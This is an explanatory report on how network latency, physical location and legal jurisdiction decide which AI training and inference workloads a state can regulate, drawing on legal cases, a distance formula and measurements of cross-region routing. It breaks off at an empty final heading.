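# Latency, physical location and which AI workloads a state can regulate

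## The question, the kinds of jurisdiction and the kinds of AI workload

Artificial intelligence runs on physical machines, mostly in data centres, which are on some state's territory. The people who use the AI may live in another state, and the company that operates it may be from a third. Latency, the delay between sending a request and getting a response, limits how far apart the machine and the user can be. Where that limit is loose, a company can choose which country to run the machines in, which may affect which governments can inspect the work, fine the company or switch the machines off.

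A user in Paris might type a question into a US company's chatbot and get an answer computed on a server near Stockholm. This is an ordinary arrangement. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to AI models and offers a service that spreads customers' requests over several sites. AWS's *Amazon Nova understanding models available in Europe and Asia Pacific* (2025) lists both Paris and Stockholm among the places where customers can use this service. AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* describes the same service for Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic. When a request enters at Zurich, software sends it to whichever site suits best at that moment, in Switzerland, Sweden, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland or Germany. The user does not choose the country, but the business that built the application can find it afterwards in a log. AWS's sample log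 entry shows a request from Zurich that was processed in Spain.

Three states therefore have some connection with one answer, because the user is in France, the machine is in Sweden and the company is in the United States. The question is what each state can do about that answer.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into the powers to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of the American Society of International Law's handbook for judges, uses this division. A state prescribes when it applies its law to people or conduct, for instance by passing a statute on the answers that a US company's chatbot gives to people in France. It adjudicates when its courts hear a case against that company. It enforces when it compels obedience or punishes disobedience, for instance when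 police remove servers from a building or a bailiff seizes the money in a bank account.

A state's power to make rules extends well beyond its borders. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) explains that a state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are. Under the "effects doctrine", it may also apply its law to conduct abroad that does harm at home. Courts have applied this to the internet. Course material from Tampere University in Finland describes courts claiming authority over unlawful content because people inside the state can open it, wherever the server is, and cites France's prohibition, in a 2000 case, on offering Nazi memorabilia for sale. International law therefore leaves France considerable room to make rules about an answer that a machine in Sweden produced.

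Enforcement, by contrast, is "primarily territorial", in the words of the American Society of International Law, and one state's officers may investigate or make arrests in another state only if that state consents. The handbook's example is collecting a court judgment, which depends on where the assets are. Even if a US court has full authority over the parties to a case and the rules in dispute, the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy the judgment. It may, however, collect a foreign court's judgment from assets on US soil even if no US court could have heard the original case. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes recognized this limit on enforcement in 1911, when he wrote that a state may punish someone who causes harm from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

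Borders limit enforcement much more than they limit rule-making, partly because of reciprocity. States are legal equals, and Oxman describes the law of jurisdiction as a balance between each state's wish to pursue its own policies and its wish to be free of interference by others. If French police could raid a server hall in Stockholm, Swedish police could do the same in Paris. There is also a practical reason, which is that officers on foreign soil depend on the authorities there. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) gives both reasons why US investigators need the host country's agreement, and preferably its help. Remote access can also violate a country's sovereignty if investigators enter computers there without its permission, even to trace a crime, according to a teaching module from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office.

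The boundary is unclear in one increasingly common case, when a state sends no officer across a border but orders a service provider to hand over data held abroad. Shurson (2025), in *Investigative Jurisdiction*, notes that this seems to conflict with the old prohibition. To enforce such an order, the state still needs leverage over the company, usually through staff, money or customers within the state's reach.

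A dispute over the chatbot Grok shows that a state can have some of the three powers without the others. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and is available through his social media platform X. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into X in January 2025 and later widened it to cover Grok, over alleged Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) reports that investigators searched X's French premises in February 2026, an act of enforcement on French soil, and then summoned Musk to a voluntary interview on April 20. Musk did not appear, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Justice Department had refused to assist. In May investigating judges took over the case and could issue a warrant if he ignored a further summons, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation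 into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk denies the accusations and calls the investigation politically motivated.

A French warrant has little effect on a person who stays in the United States if the US government declines to help. French authorities arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, in 2024 after he flew into Paris. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Musk probably would not have been arrested even if he had come to France, because Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the US government's support. That support extends to Musk's disputes with the EU. In September 2026 the United States applied to join, on X's side, a lawsuit in the EU's General Court against a European Commission decision, as the US Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

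Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026) mentions that Malaysia and Indonesia had both suspended access to Grok by January 2026. Neither country needed a foreign prosecutor to do this, because a state can act on the networks and users inside its own borders. A suspension stops the service for people in the country, but it does not let anyone inspect the model or the machines.

Under the strict test these cases suggest, a state can actually regulate a workload if it can enforce its rules without another state's help. A workload here is a computing job, such as answering a chat message, considered apart from the machine that runs it. The test excludes help under treaties, since the other government can refuse it, but counts a company's obedience if the company obeys because of something the state could do alone, such as blocking the service or taking money from a local account. The test is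 arguably too harsh on France in the Stockholm example, because France and Sweden are both EU members and their authorities cooperate routinely. But it distinguishes what a state can do alone from what depends on another government's goodwill, which France did not have from Washington in the Grok case.

### The four jurisdictional hooks

A state needs a legal claim before it can enforce anything. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "jurisdictional hook" for the legal basis on which a government claims authority over something otherwise outside its jurisdiction. Four facts can supply a hook for AI computing.

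- The place of the machine. Sweden can send inspectors into the data centre near Stockholm because the building is in Sweden.
- The nationality of the operator. The United States can give orders to a US company about what it does abroad, and the CLOUD Act, a US statute on access to data, uses this hook.
- The place of the users. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies the EU's rules to companies outside the Union that place AI systems on its market, and to those whose systems produce output that people use in the Union.
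- Control of an input, such as chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and so has a say over data centres that it does not host and that its companies do not run.

Several states can have grounds for jurisdiction over the same workload. If the Stockholm server runs on US-designed chips, the United States may have two. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) makes a similar division of control over AI computing, based on the territory where the data centres stand, the nationality of the companies that own them, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. This scheme covers who has the computing power but not who uses it.

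A jurisdictional hook gives a state a claim to regulate, which Richardson and colleagues warn against confusing with control. They write that whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of a machine depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The AI Act may well cover a company that has no office, bank account or paying customer in Europe, but collecting a fine from it would be difficult.

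### Training, inference and the places where they run

The two broad kinds of AI workload are training and inference. Training is the computing that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. For a large model it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and no user is waiting for a reply. Inference is running the finished model to produce an output, and the acceptable delay depends on the job. A chatbot user may tolerate a pause that would spoil a spoken conversation, a car that must brake for a pedestrian can tolerate far less, and a company that wants a million old documents sorted by morning hardly cares about delay.

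Much of this work runs in cloud regions. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* uses academic researchers' definition of a cloud region as a cluster of large, interconnected data centres. A cloud provider offers each region to customers as one location, such as "Stockholm" or "Paris" in AWS's lists.

Three terms for keeping computing within a country sound alike but mean different things. Data residency means keeping data, or its processing, in a named place by contract or by choice. Data can be stored in one place and processed in another. AWS says that when it routes a Swiss customer's prompt to Stockholm, the customer's logs and stored files stay in Zurich, and the Swedish site keeps the text only in memory. However, AWS's general documentation, *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, warns that in regions that customers must normally switch on themselves, AWS may store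 prompts and outputs to detect abuse. A customer who believes that its data "stays in Switzerland" should therefore check which data this covers, and whether it applies to processing as well as storage.

Data localisation is a legal duty to keep data, or its processing, inside a territory. A hospital is subject to localisation if the law requires it to keep its records in France, but if it keeps them there because its patients prefer it, it has chosen data residency. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces the wish to have residents' data processed in their own country to the idea of "internet sovereignty", which the Chinese government set out in a 2010 white paper.

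Cloud sovereignty means that a cloud service is free from foreign legal orders and foreign shut-off, wherever its servers are. A data centre in Paris can satisfy every residency contract and localisation law in France and still lack sovereignty if its operator must obey a foreign government. People use the term loosely, though, and Yew and colleagues distinguish four meanings in policy debates: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, with four tiers that set different requirements for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys the "sovereign" products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google,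 AWS and OpenAI, and reports that they increase domestic control in some respects but often reconfigure a customer's dependencies.

### Moving a workload, and what holds it in place

"Moving" a workload abroad can mean any of three operations, which differ widely in cost. One is rerouting, which sends the job to another existing site. It takes a fraction of a second and can happen separately for every request. AWS gives the network delay between Zurich and Stockholm as 27 milliseconds and charges nothing extra for routing within its European group of regions. For one Claude model, customers who let AWS use its regions worldwide paid about 10% less than for standard regional service. Rerouting requires spare machines at the destination with the right model already on them.

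New siting means building the next data centre in a different country. Existing machines stay where they are, so the change takes effect only when the new site opens, often years after the decision. The firm must also find land, grid connections and a lot of capital. Moving hardware means shipping existing machines to the new location. That can be quicker than building if an empty hall with electricity is available, but the owner pays for freight and installation, may need export and import permits, and earns nothing from the machines while they are in transit.

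A regulator who hears that a firm "could just leave" should therefore ask which of these operations the firm has in mind. Some workloads cannot easily use any of them, because something ties them to a place:

- users who will not wait, as in a spoken conversation
- machines in the physical world, such as a car or a factory robot, that must react at once
- data rules that forbid the data to leave
- other servers that the workload must reach quickly, such as a stock exchange's trading system
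- electricity, since a large data centre needs a grid or power plant able to supply it
- chips, which may be scarce or barred from export to the country in question

Latency limits where a workload can run when users are waiting for a response, when it controls physical machines, or when it must exchange data quickly with other servers. Its location can also be limited by data rules, which a legislature can change. The supply of electricity and chips limits where large amounts of computing can exist, even for a job like training, in which nobody is waiting.

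The fear that AI computing will slip away from regulators rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Physics lets some workloads run abroad.
2. Firms will move those workloads when rules cost more than moving.
3. A workload that has moved escapes the state that made the rules.

All three have to hold for the same workload. If training can go anywhere, that says nothing about the software that steers a car.

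Calculation and measurement can settle most of the question of what physics allows. The speed of light in glass fibre sets a minimum delay for any distance, and network measurements show how much longer real connections take. Whether the actual delay is acceptable depends on how much each use can tolerate.

What firms will do is harder to establish, because a firm that threatens to leave has a reason to exaggerate. Better evidence comes from where companies have put their data centres, and from what happened when a government banned or taxed some kind of computing or when a site became dangerous. This evidence can still mislead, since a firm may leave after a new rule because electricity is cheaper elsewhere, or stay because the rule was too mild to matter.

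Whether a workload escapes regulation by moving depends on law and power. Suppose the US company responds to a new European rule by answering the Paris prompt from Virginia instead of Stockholm. Sweden can no longer regulate the workload on the ground that the machine is in its territory, but the operator is still a US company, the user is still in Paris, and the chips still come from the same supplier. Evidence on whether states can regulate the workload through the operator, the user or the chips comes from the rules that stock exchanges and their supervisors apply to nearby servers, court cases about data that foreign companies hold, the terms on which states admit models trained elsewhere, and the record of export controls on chips.

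## Calculating how far from its users a workload can run

Most long-distance traffic travels as light through glass fibre, where light moves more slowly than in a vacuum. *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (2021) gives its speed in a common long-distance fibre as about 204,000 km per second, or roughly 200 km per millisecond.

Cables are also longer than the straight line between two places, by a factor written as k in the formula below. In *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018) calculated the shortest fibre routes between 120 large US population centres and found a typical k of about 1.3. Delays on the public internet matched a k of about 2.1, partly because network operators prefer cheap routes to short ones. The examples here use a k of 1.5, which suits a company that chooses its routes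 with some care.

### The formula

Let T be the latency budget, meaning the longest total delay at which a use still works. Let C be the computing time, d the straight-line distance in kilometres, and n the number of exchanges that must happen one after another. An exchange is a message out and a reply back, so the signal covers 2kd kilometres of cable and needs 2kd/200 milliseconds. The use works if the computing and all the exchanges fit inside the budget:

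C + 2knd/200 ≤ T

Solving for d gives the greatest possible distance, with times in milliseconds:

d = 200(T − C)/(2kn)

If k is 1.5 and the workload needs a single exchange, each spare millisecond allows about 67 km of distance from the user. Suppose a control loop, which reads a sensor and adjusts a machine, has to finish in 10 ms and spends 5 ms computing. The remaining 5 ms allow about 330 km. A voice reply with 100 ms to spare can come from about 6,700 km away. A chat reply with a second to spare could come from about 67,000 km away, which is more than the Earth's circumference.

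No two places are more than about 20,000 km apart along the Earth's surface. At that distance one exchange takes 300 ms, so any workload that can tolerate that delay on each exchange can run anywhere. The formula gives shorter times for real pairs of cities, such as 77 ms for New York and Dublin, 143 ms for São Paulo and London, and 234 ms for Toronto and Sydney.

| Use | Spare time | Exchanges | Greatest distance, k = 1.5 | Greatest distance, k = 2.1 |
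|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | 5 ms | 1 | 330 km | 240 km |
| Voice reply | 100 ms | 1 | 6,700 km | 4,800 km |
| Chat reply, connection already open | 1,000 ms | 1 | anywhere | anywhere |
| Chat reply, new connection | 1,000 ms | 3 | anywhere | 15,900 km |

These distances do not match national borders. A radius of 330 km around Paris includes Brussels and stops just short of London, so a French factory could in principle compute its control loop in Belgium. The same radius around Kansas City stays well inside the United States. For the voice reply, a server for users in Paris could be in New York or Dubai if k is 1.5, but both are too far away if k is 2.1.

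### How long people will wait

How far from its users a voice workload can run depends heavily on the latency budget, and researchers disagree about what that should be. People in conversation often leave only a couple of hundred milliseconds between turns, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). *Shaping Opinion* (2026) puts the delay that people tolerate in telecommunications at 300 to 600 ms, and the point where immersion breaks at one second. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, counts a reply as late only from 2.75 seconds, or from four seconds if the agent had to call another program. OpenAI's GPT Realtime replies about a second after the speaker pauses, according to *People Making Conversation* (2026).

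Computing uses up most of the stricter latency budgets. *TurnGuide* (2025) breaks down one speech model's theoretical delay into 0.01 seconds to encode the user's speech, 0.3 seconds for the language model and 0.38 seconds to produce sound, for a total of 0.69 seconds. The paper calls anything under 0.7 seconds usually acceptable. With that limit, the model has 0.01 seconds to spare and must run within about 670 km of the user. If the limit is one second, it has 0.31 seconds to spare and can run anywhere on Earth. Both limits are defensible, so the choice between them decides whether this workload has to stay in its region.

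Faster chips and better software also let a workload run 6,700 km farther from its users for every 100 ms they save on computing. Developers can hide some of the delay too. The system in *Shaping Opinion* plays a ready-made filler sound and moves an on-screen character's eyes while the language model generates the answer. If the small program that picks the filler runs near the user, the large model can be much farther away.

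Chat users tolerate longer delays. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) list the classic thresholds from research on computer use: 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one second preserves the flow of thought, and after ten seconds attention drifts. They gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin its answer (the time to first token). The delay made no clear difference to how people used the chatbot, and those who waited two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful.

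Current models can delay a response far more than distance does. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports that GPT-5's median time to first token was between 0.9 and 1.8 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and between 22 and 53 seconds at its highest. Moving the machine to the far side of the Earth would add 300 ms, or about one per cent of the longer waits.

Distance could still matter commercially. Tan and colleagues ran their experiment on crowdworkers doing an assigned task, who had no faster chatbot to switch to. The same paper cites research on web search in which people noticed delays above about a second and preferred the faster of two pages with identical content. A company might therefore keep its servers near its customers, even though the service would work from much farther away.

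### Streamed answers and repeated exchanges

Chatbots usually send an answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, as the model produces them. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, but those are already on the server, so it can keep sending tokens without waiting for the user's machine to reply. Distance therefore delays every token by the same amount. At 25 tokens a second, the rate in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds to appear. If the server is on the far side of the Earth from the user, the answer starts and finishes 0.3 seconds later. If the server had to wait for a reply after each token, the same answer would take an extra two and a half minutes.

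Opening a connection takes extra exchanges. Commonly, one exchange establishes the connection and another sets up encryption before the first message is sent, so n is 3 for that message and 1 for later messages on the same connection. At 10,000 km, where an exchange takes 150 ms, the first reply includes 450 ms of travel time. A voice service can open its connection before anyone speaks, so that the set-up doesn't delay the conversation.

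An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may have to exchange messages with other software hundreds of times. It might search a database, read the result and then decide which file to open. If it makes 100 such tool calls in sequence and the tools are 10,000 km away, the travel time is 100 × 150 ms, or 15 seconds. With five seconds of computing per step, the task takes over eight minutes without the travel time, so the distance adds 3 per cent. It adds even less if the agent can make some of the calls at the same time.

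Here the distance between the model and its tools matters, and the user may be somewhere else. A program that makes 10,000 small database queries in sequence from 10,000 km away would lose 25 minutes to network delay, so its owner would want to run it beside the database. If a data rule keeps the database in France, the program may have to stay nearby for speed, even if the rule does not mention the program.

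### Volume, queues and price

The formula covers delay but not the amount of data. Text needs very little network capacity: a 500-token answer in English is about two kilobytes, and a stream of 25 tokens a second needs less than one kilobit per second. A high-definition video stream might need five megabits per second, about 6,000 times as much, and a thousand cameras would need five gigabits per second continuously.

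Sending a large file also takes time. A 100-megabyte video clip takes eight seconds over a line of 100 megabits per second, whether the machine is in the next town or on another continent, if the route can sustain that rate. Longer routes cost more, however. The US prices that Bozkurt and colleagues collected were about 25 cents a month per gigabit per second per kilometre, for a multi-year lease of a high-capacity line. At that rate, the thousand cameras would cost about $1,500 a month over 1,200 km and $12,500 over 10,000 km. These estimates are rough, since the prices are old and undersea capacity may cost more, but they suggest that sending live video over long distances is possible, though expensive.

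A single value of k also hides a lot of variation between routes. Bozkurt and colleagues measured round trips of at least 15.1 ms between Salt Lake City and Phoenix, although light could cover the known fibre route there and back in 9.25 ms. They also found that fibre providers sometimes add spools of extra cable to sell different speeds as different services. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) describes how packets between nearby places can even take detours across the globe. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling places out than for confirming that a service will work from a given city, which requires measured delays.

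Queues can outweigh the advantage of being close. If the nearest data centre has a two-second queue for its chips, an idle one on the far side of the Earth will answer sooner. Network queues are harder to plan for. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, cites findings that the slowest one per cent of messages between distant sites can take ten to a hundred times as long as the typical message. A chat user would rarely notice, but a machine that needs every instruction on time can fail because of one late message.

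### Training and the distance between chips

No user waits for a training run, so the formula puts no limit on how far it can be from the public. But the chips need each other's results to continue, and they exchange them so often that n becomes very large. If one training step needs 1,000 exchanges in sequence, at 40 microseconds each, the exchanges take 40 ms. If the chips were 10,000 km apart, the same step would take two and a half minutes, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

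Engineers divide the work among chips in several ways, some of which need far more communication than others. In tensor parallelism, chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must exchange partial results within every layer of the model. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, sometimes split among its members, and processes different examples. The groups combine their corrections at each step. Li and colleagues report that Meta keeps tensor parallelism inside one zone of a building and uses data parallelism between buildings. In Meta's network, 99 per cent of messages arrive within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings.

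The need for short cables also affects building design. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in linking chips, and says the company's new AI data centres have two storeys so that racks can sit closer together.

The cluster as a whole can be anywhere with enough electricity, because relatively little data has to move in or out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that text would take about 13 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. The finished weights, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 18 minutes.

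Electricity is also why companies want to spread one training run over several sites. Li and colleagues write that power and grid limits prevent a single site from supporting hundreds of thousands of chips working in step. Meta has therefore trained on more than 100,000 chips across neighbouring buildings since Llama 4. At greater distances, how the work is arranged across chips matters more. In the study's simulations, links with a one-millisecond delay (about 200 km of fibre) slowed training especially badly when 1,024 chips passed small pieces of data around a ring.

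NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips split between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The round trip took 21 ms, which implies a k of 2.1, and training still ran at over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site. The software combined results within each site, sent only the combined results over the long link, and did other computing while the data travelled. Microsoft has since linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes them as part of a network that supports one training job.

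Much larger runs look feasible in theory. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 US sites connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each batch of data would take about five seconds to process, and the sites would then need about 220 ms to synchronise. Even if no synchronisation overlapped with computing, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than one per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

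This plan would be hard to carry out across an ocean because of limited cable capacity, not delay. Each link between neighbouring sites must carry six petabits per second, which Epoch AI puts at 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. A company splitting such a run between the United States and Europe would need about 30 cables like MAREA, or a method that sends much less data.

In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging an update with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which no site has to wait for the slowest one. This version matched ordinary training on standard tests for models of up to nine billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter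 model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

The new version also keeps running when a site fails. In tests, training continued after it lost whole groups of chips, and the groups rejoined later. If eight equal sites in eight countries shared such a run, a government that switched off its local site would reduce the run's computing power by about an eighth but not stop it. However, Google's four regions were all in the United States, and so within one government's jurisdiction.

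Other groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections, using computers that belong to many people. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest such run they know of, in which they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, trained for 30 steps between updates, and compressed its updates more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run, in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days.

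Slow links still delay these projects. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter run, the machines computed for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes synchronising, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Splitting a DiLoCo run over eight sites also lowers the model's quality about as much as cutting its computing by a third. It may be possible to shrink the updates further. In simulations, Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, found that five bits per value were enough, where 16 are common, and that sites could miss two per cent of the exchanges with little harm. Both figures come from a model with only 22,000 parameters, so they may not hold for large models.

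Scale is the larger obstacle. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B still took only about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. This gap matters, Epoch AI points out, because many proposals for regulating AI assume that important training happens in a few large data centres, or in sites joined by dedicated fibre, which governments can find. The computing used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the largest models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips from volunteers and small companies.

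## Measured delays when inference runs in another region

By the distance formula, a chat reply can come from anywhere on Earth, but travel through the cable is only one source of delay. Much of the wait before an answer begins occurs inside the data centre, where the model works in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid reprocessing earlier text. A longer prompt therefore delays the start of the answer, whereas a longer answer only takes more time to finish.

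A request may have to wait for a free chip before prefill can begin. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) counts this wait as part of the time to first token, so that time can be long even if the machine processes the request quickly. The wait can far exceed the travel time through any cable. In a burst of requests that *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes, the time in the queue grew from 0.1 to 5.8 seconds, while the time from leaving the queue to the first token grew only from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds.

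### Delays between AWS regions

Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, tested on AWS whether a distant region with a shorter queue can answer sooner than a near one. They sent requests from seven AWS regions to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in six regions, and recorded the time to first token. They took 40 measurements every 15 minutes for three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026, for a total of over 900,000 samples. Their prompts had fewer than ten tokens, so prefill took very little time and the differences came mostly from the network and time spent in queues.

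The median delay generally rose with distance and was lowest when the request stayed in its own region. Martin and Dogar found a different pattern in the 95th percentile, the delay that only the slowest 5 per cent of requests exceed. This delay was much higher for machines in Northern Virginia, Oregon and London than for those elsewhere, even when the request came from the same region. For requests that started in these three regions, the 95th percentile was lowest when they went to another continent.

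The median delay on London's machines was higher during the local daytime, but even at its daily peak it stayed below the median for requests from London to Mumbai, the most distant region. Among the slowest tenth of requests, London's delays spiked while Mumbai's stayed fairly steady, and at some hours Mumbai's were shorter.

Queues are the most likely explanation for the spikes. In January the researchers also timed how long it took to open a network connection, which uses the cables but not the chips that run the model. These times hardly varied, either within London or between London and Mumbai, so the spikes probably arose after the requests had reached the data centre. The daytime rise in London's delays also fits this explanation, since more people nearby are working then, but Oregon had no such pattern. Martin and Dogar could not see inside AWS's service, and a limit on requests at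 busy times might produce similar delays.

A company in London would gain by sending Mumbai only the requests that would otherwise get stuck in a queue, and it would need some knowledge of the queues to identify them. If it sent everything to Mumbai, most of its answers would start later.

It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024, and AWS may keep few machines for an old model, which would make queues more likely. Large models also run in fewer places. Claude Opus 4.1 was available in only three AWS regions when the researchers mapped where models ran. Because the prompts were tiny, the measurements leave out prefill, which can take longer than sending data across an ocean. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, gives a trillion-parameter model's prefill times as 0.44 seconds for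 about a thousand tokens and 7.4 seconds for 128,000.

A smaller test covers newer models. In April 2026 an engineer made 1,260 calls, each with a short question, from six AWS regions to Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models. The results appear in chaosreload's *Amazon Bedrock Cross-Region Inference Profile 实测*. The test compared Bedrock's worldwide routing, which may send a request to any of AWS's commercial regions, with routing inside one geography, such as the EU or Japan. The table gives the median time, in milliseconds, until the first data came back.

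| Request sent from | Claude Sonnet 4.6, in geography | Claude Sonnet 4.6, worldwide | Nova 2 Lite, in geography | Nova 2 Lite, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 860 | 822 | 405 | 390 |
| Oregon | 904 | 881 | 333 | 344 |
| Frankfurt | 766 | 947 | 379 | 764 |
| Tokyo | 663 | 988 | 336 | 673 |
| Singapore | not offered | 1,020 | not offered | 592 |
| Sydney | 788 | 1,114 | not offered | 708 |

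Worldwide routing barely changed the delay for callers in the United States but added 181 to 384 ms for callers elsewhere. chaosreload infers that AWS kept the American requests in the United States and sent many of the others there, but did not check the logs that record where each request ran. The formula gives about 100 ms for one exchange between Frankfurt and Virginia, so distance alone may not explain the whole difference. With worldwide routing, a complete Claude answer to a caller in Frankfurt took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.5.

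Some calls in the test were also very slow under worldwide routing. From Singapore, the 99th percentile was 44 seconds for Claude and three minutes for Nova. The test made so few calls that one or two slow ones could produce these figures, but worldwide routing still does not always avoid the queues.

### Routing to free chips and stored text

Sharing work between continents makes little sense for ordinary web pages, because a server typically produces a page in a few tens of milliseconds and the trip to another region can add 200. Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *SkyLB*, a system later renamed SkyWalker, that language models are different because an answer often takes seconds or tens of seconds. The delay matters more for the start of the answer. In their example, a model with eight billion parameters on a modest Nvidia chip takes about 300 ms to read a 512-token prompt. An extra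 200 ms of network delay would lengthen the wait for the first word by two-thirds, but would hardly affect when the last word arrives.

Operators have a financial reason to accept this delay. Renting eight of Nvidia's H100 chips from AWS cost $37.56 an hour on a three-year commitment and $98.32 on demand, so operators commit to a fixed number and pay for them at night too. Because night falls at different times in different regions, their combined load varies less. In a log of real chatbot conversations, the load varied over the day by a factor of 1.3 for five regions combined, compared with 2.9 to 33 for single regions. Xia and colleagues calculate that an operator with enough chips for the combined peak would pay 40.5 per cent less than one that equipped every region for its own peak.

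The system places a load balancer, a program that distributes requests among machines, in each region. The load balancer sends a request to a local machine if one can start it immediately. If all the local machines are full, it forwards the request to the load balancer of a region with room. It treats a machine as full when requests are waiting there, rather than when a set number are running, because the same chip could handle anywhere from 20 to 50 requests at a time, depending on their length.

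In tests with up to 12 machines in the United States, Europe and Asia, SkyLB handled 1.12 to 2.06 times as many requests as existing load balancers, with delays 1.74 to 6.3 times shorter. It also cut costs by 25 per cent compared with keeping every request in the region it came from. The comparison somewhat overstates SkyLB's advantage on delay, because most of the rival systems ran from a single load balancer in the United States, so requests from Europe and Asia had to go there first.

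Stored text gives operators another reason to choose one region over another. Each new message in a chat usually comes with the whole earlier conversation, and a machine that still has the KV cache for that conversation only has to read the new part. If 90 per cent of a 100,000-token prompt is in the cache, 10,000 tokens remain. Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh (2026), in *GORGO*, therefore estimate the delay for each machine as a sum:

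time to first token = network round trip + queue + prefill of the text not in the cache

GORGO weights the terms, adjusts the weights by trial and error, and sends each request to the machine with the lowest total. The test used machines in Ashburn (Virginia), Frankfurt and Seoul, and requests modelled on a week of commercial traffic, in which 89 per cent of the text repeated something the same user had sent before. Compared with returning each conversation to the machine that handled it last, GORGO lowered the 95th percentile of the time to first token by 15.5 per cent on one test day, from 1.88 to 1.58 seconds, and by 6.9 per cent on another. The reductions in time to a complete answer were 30.9 and 14.3 per cent.

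In one trial run, the program learned to ignore queues and sent every request to the nearest machine, in Ashburn, where the load balancer was. The 95th percentile of the time to first token was 17 per cent better than under the next-best method, but the slowest complete answers took much longer. An operator that cares mainly about how soon the first word appears therefore has some reason to stay close to its users, even if that means longer queues.

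Moving a long conversation to a new region can add more delay than the distance itself does. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Context Is Not Free* that reprocessing the history adds up to 2.5 seconds of prefill. In the public chats they analysed, 40 per cent of queries came with at least 4,000 tokens of history. But this delay is a reason to keep a chat in its region only until the chat ends or the server deletes its cache. A company that moved its whole service abroad would add this delay once to each open conversation, and not to new ones.

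### Splitting one model between sites

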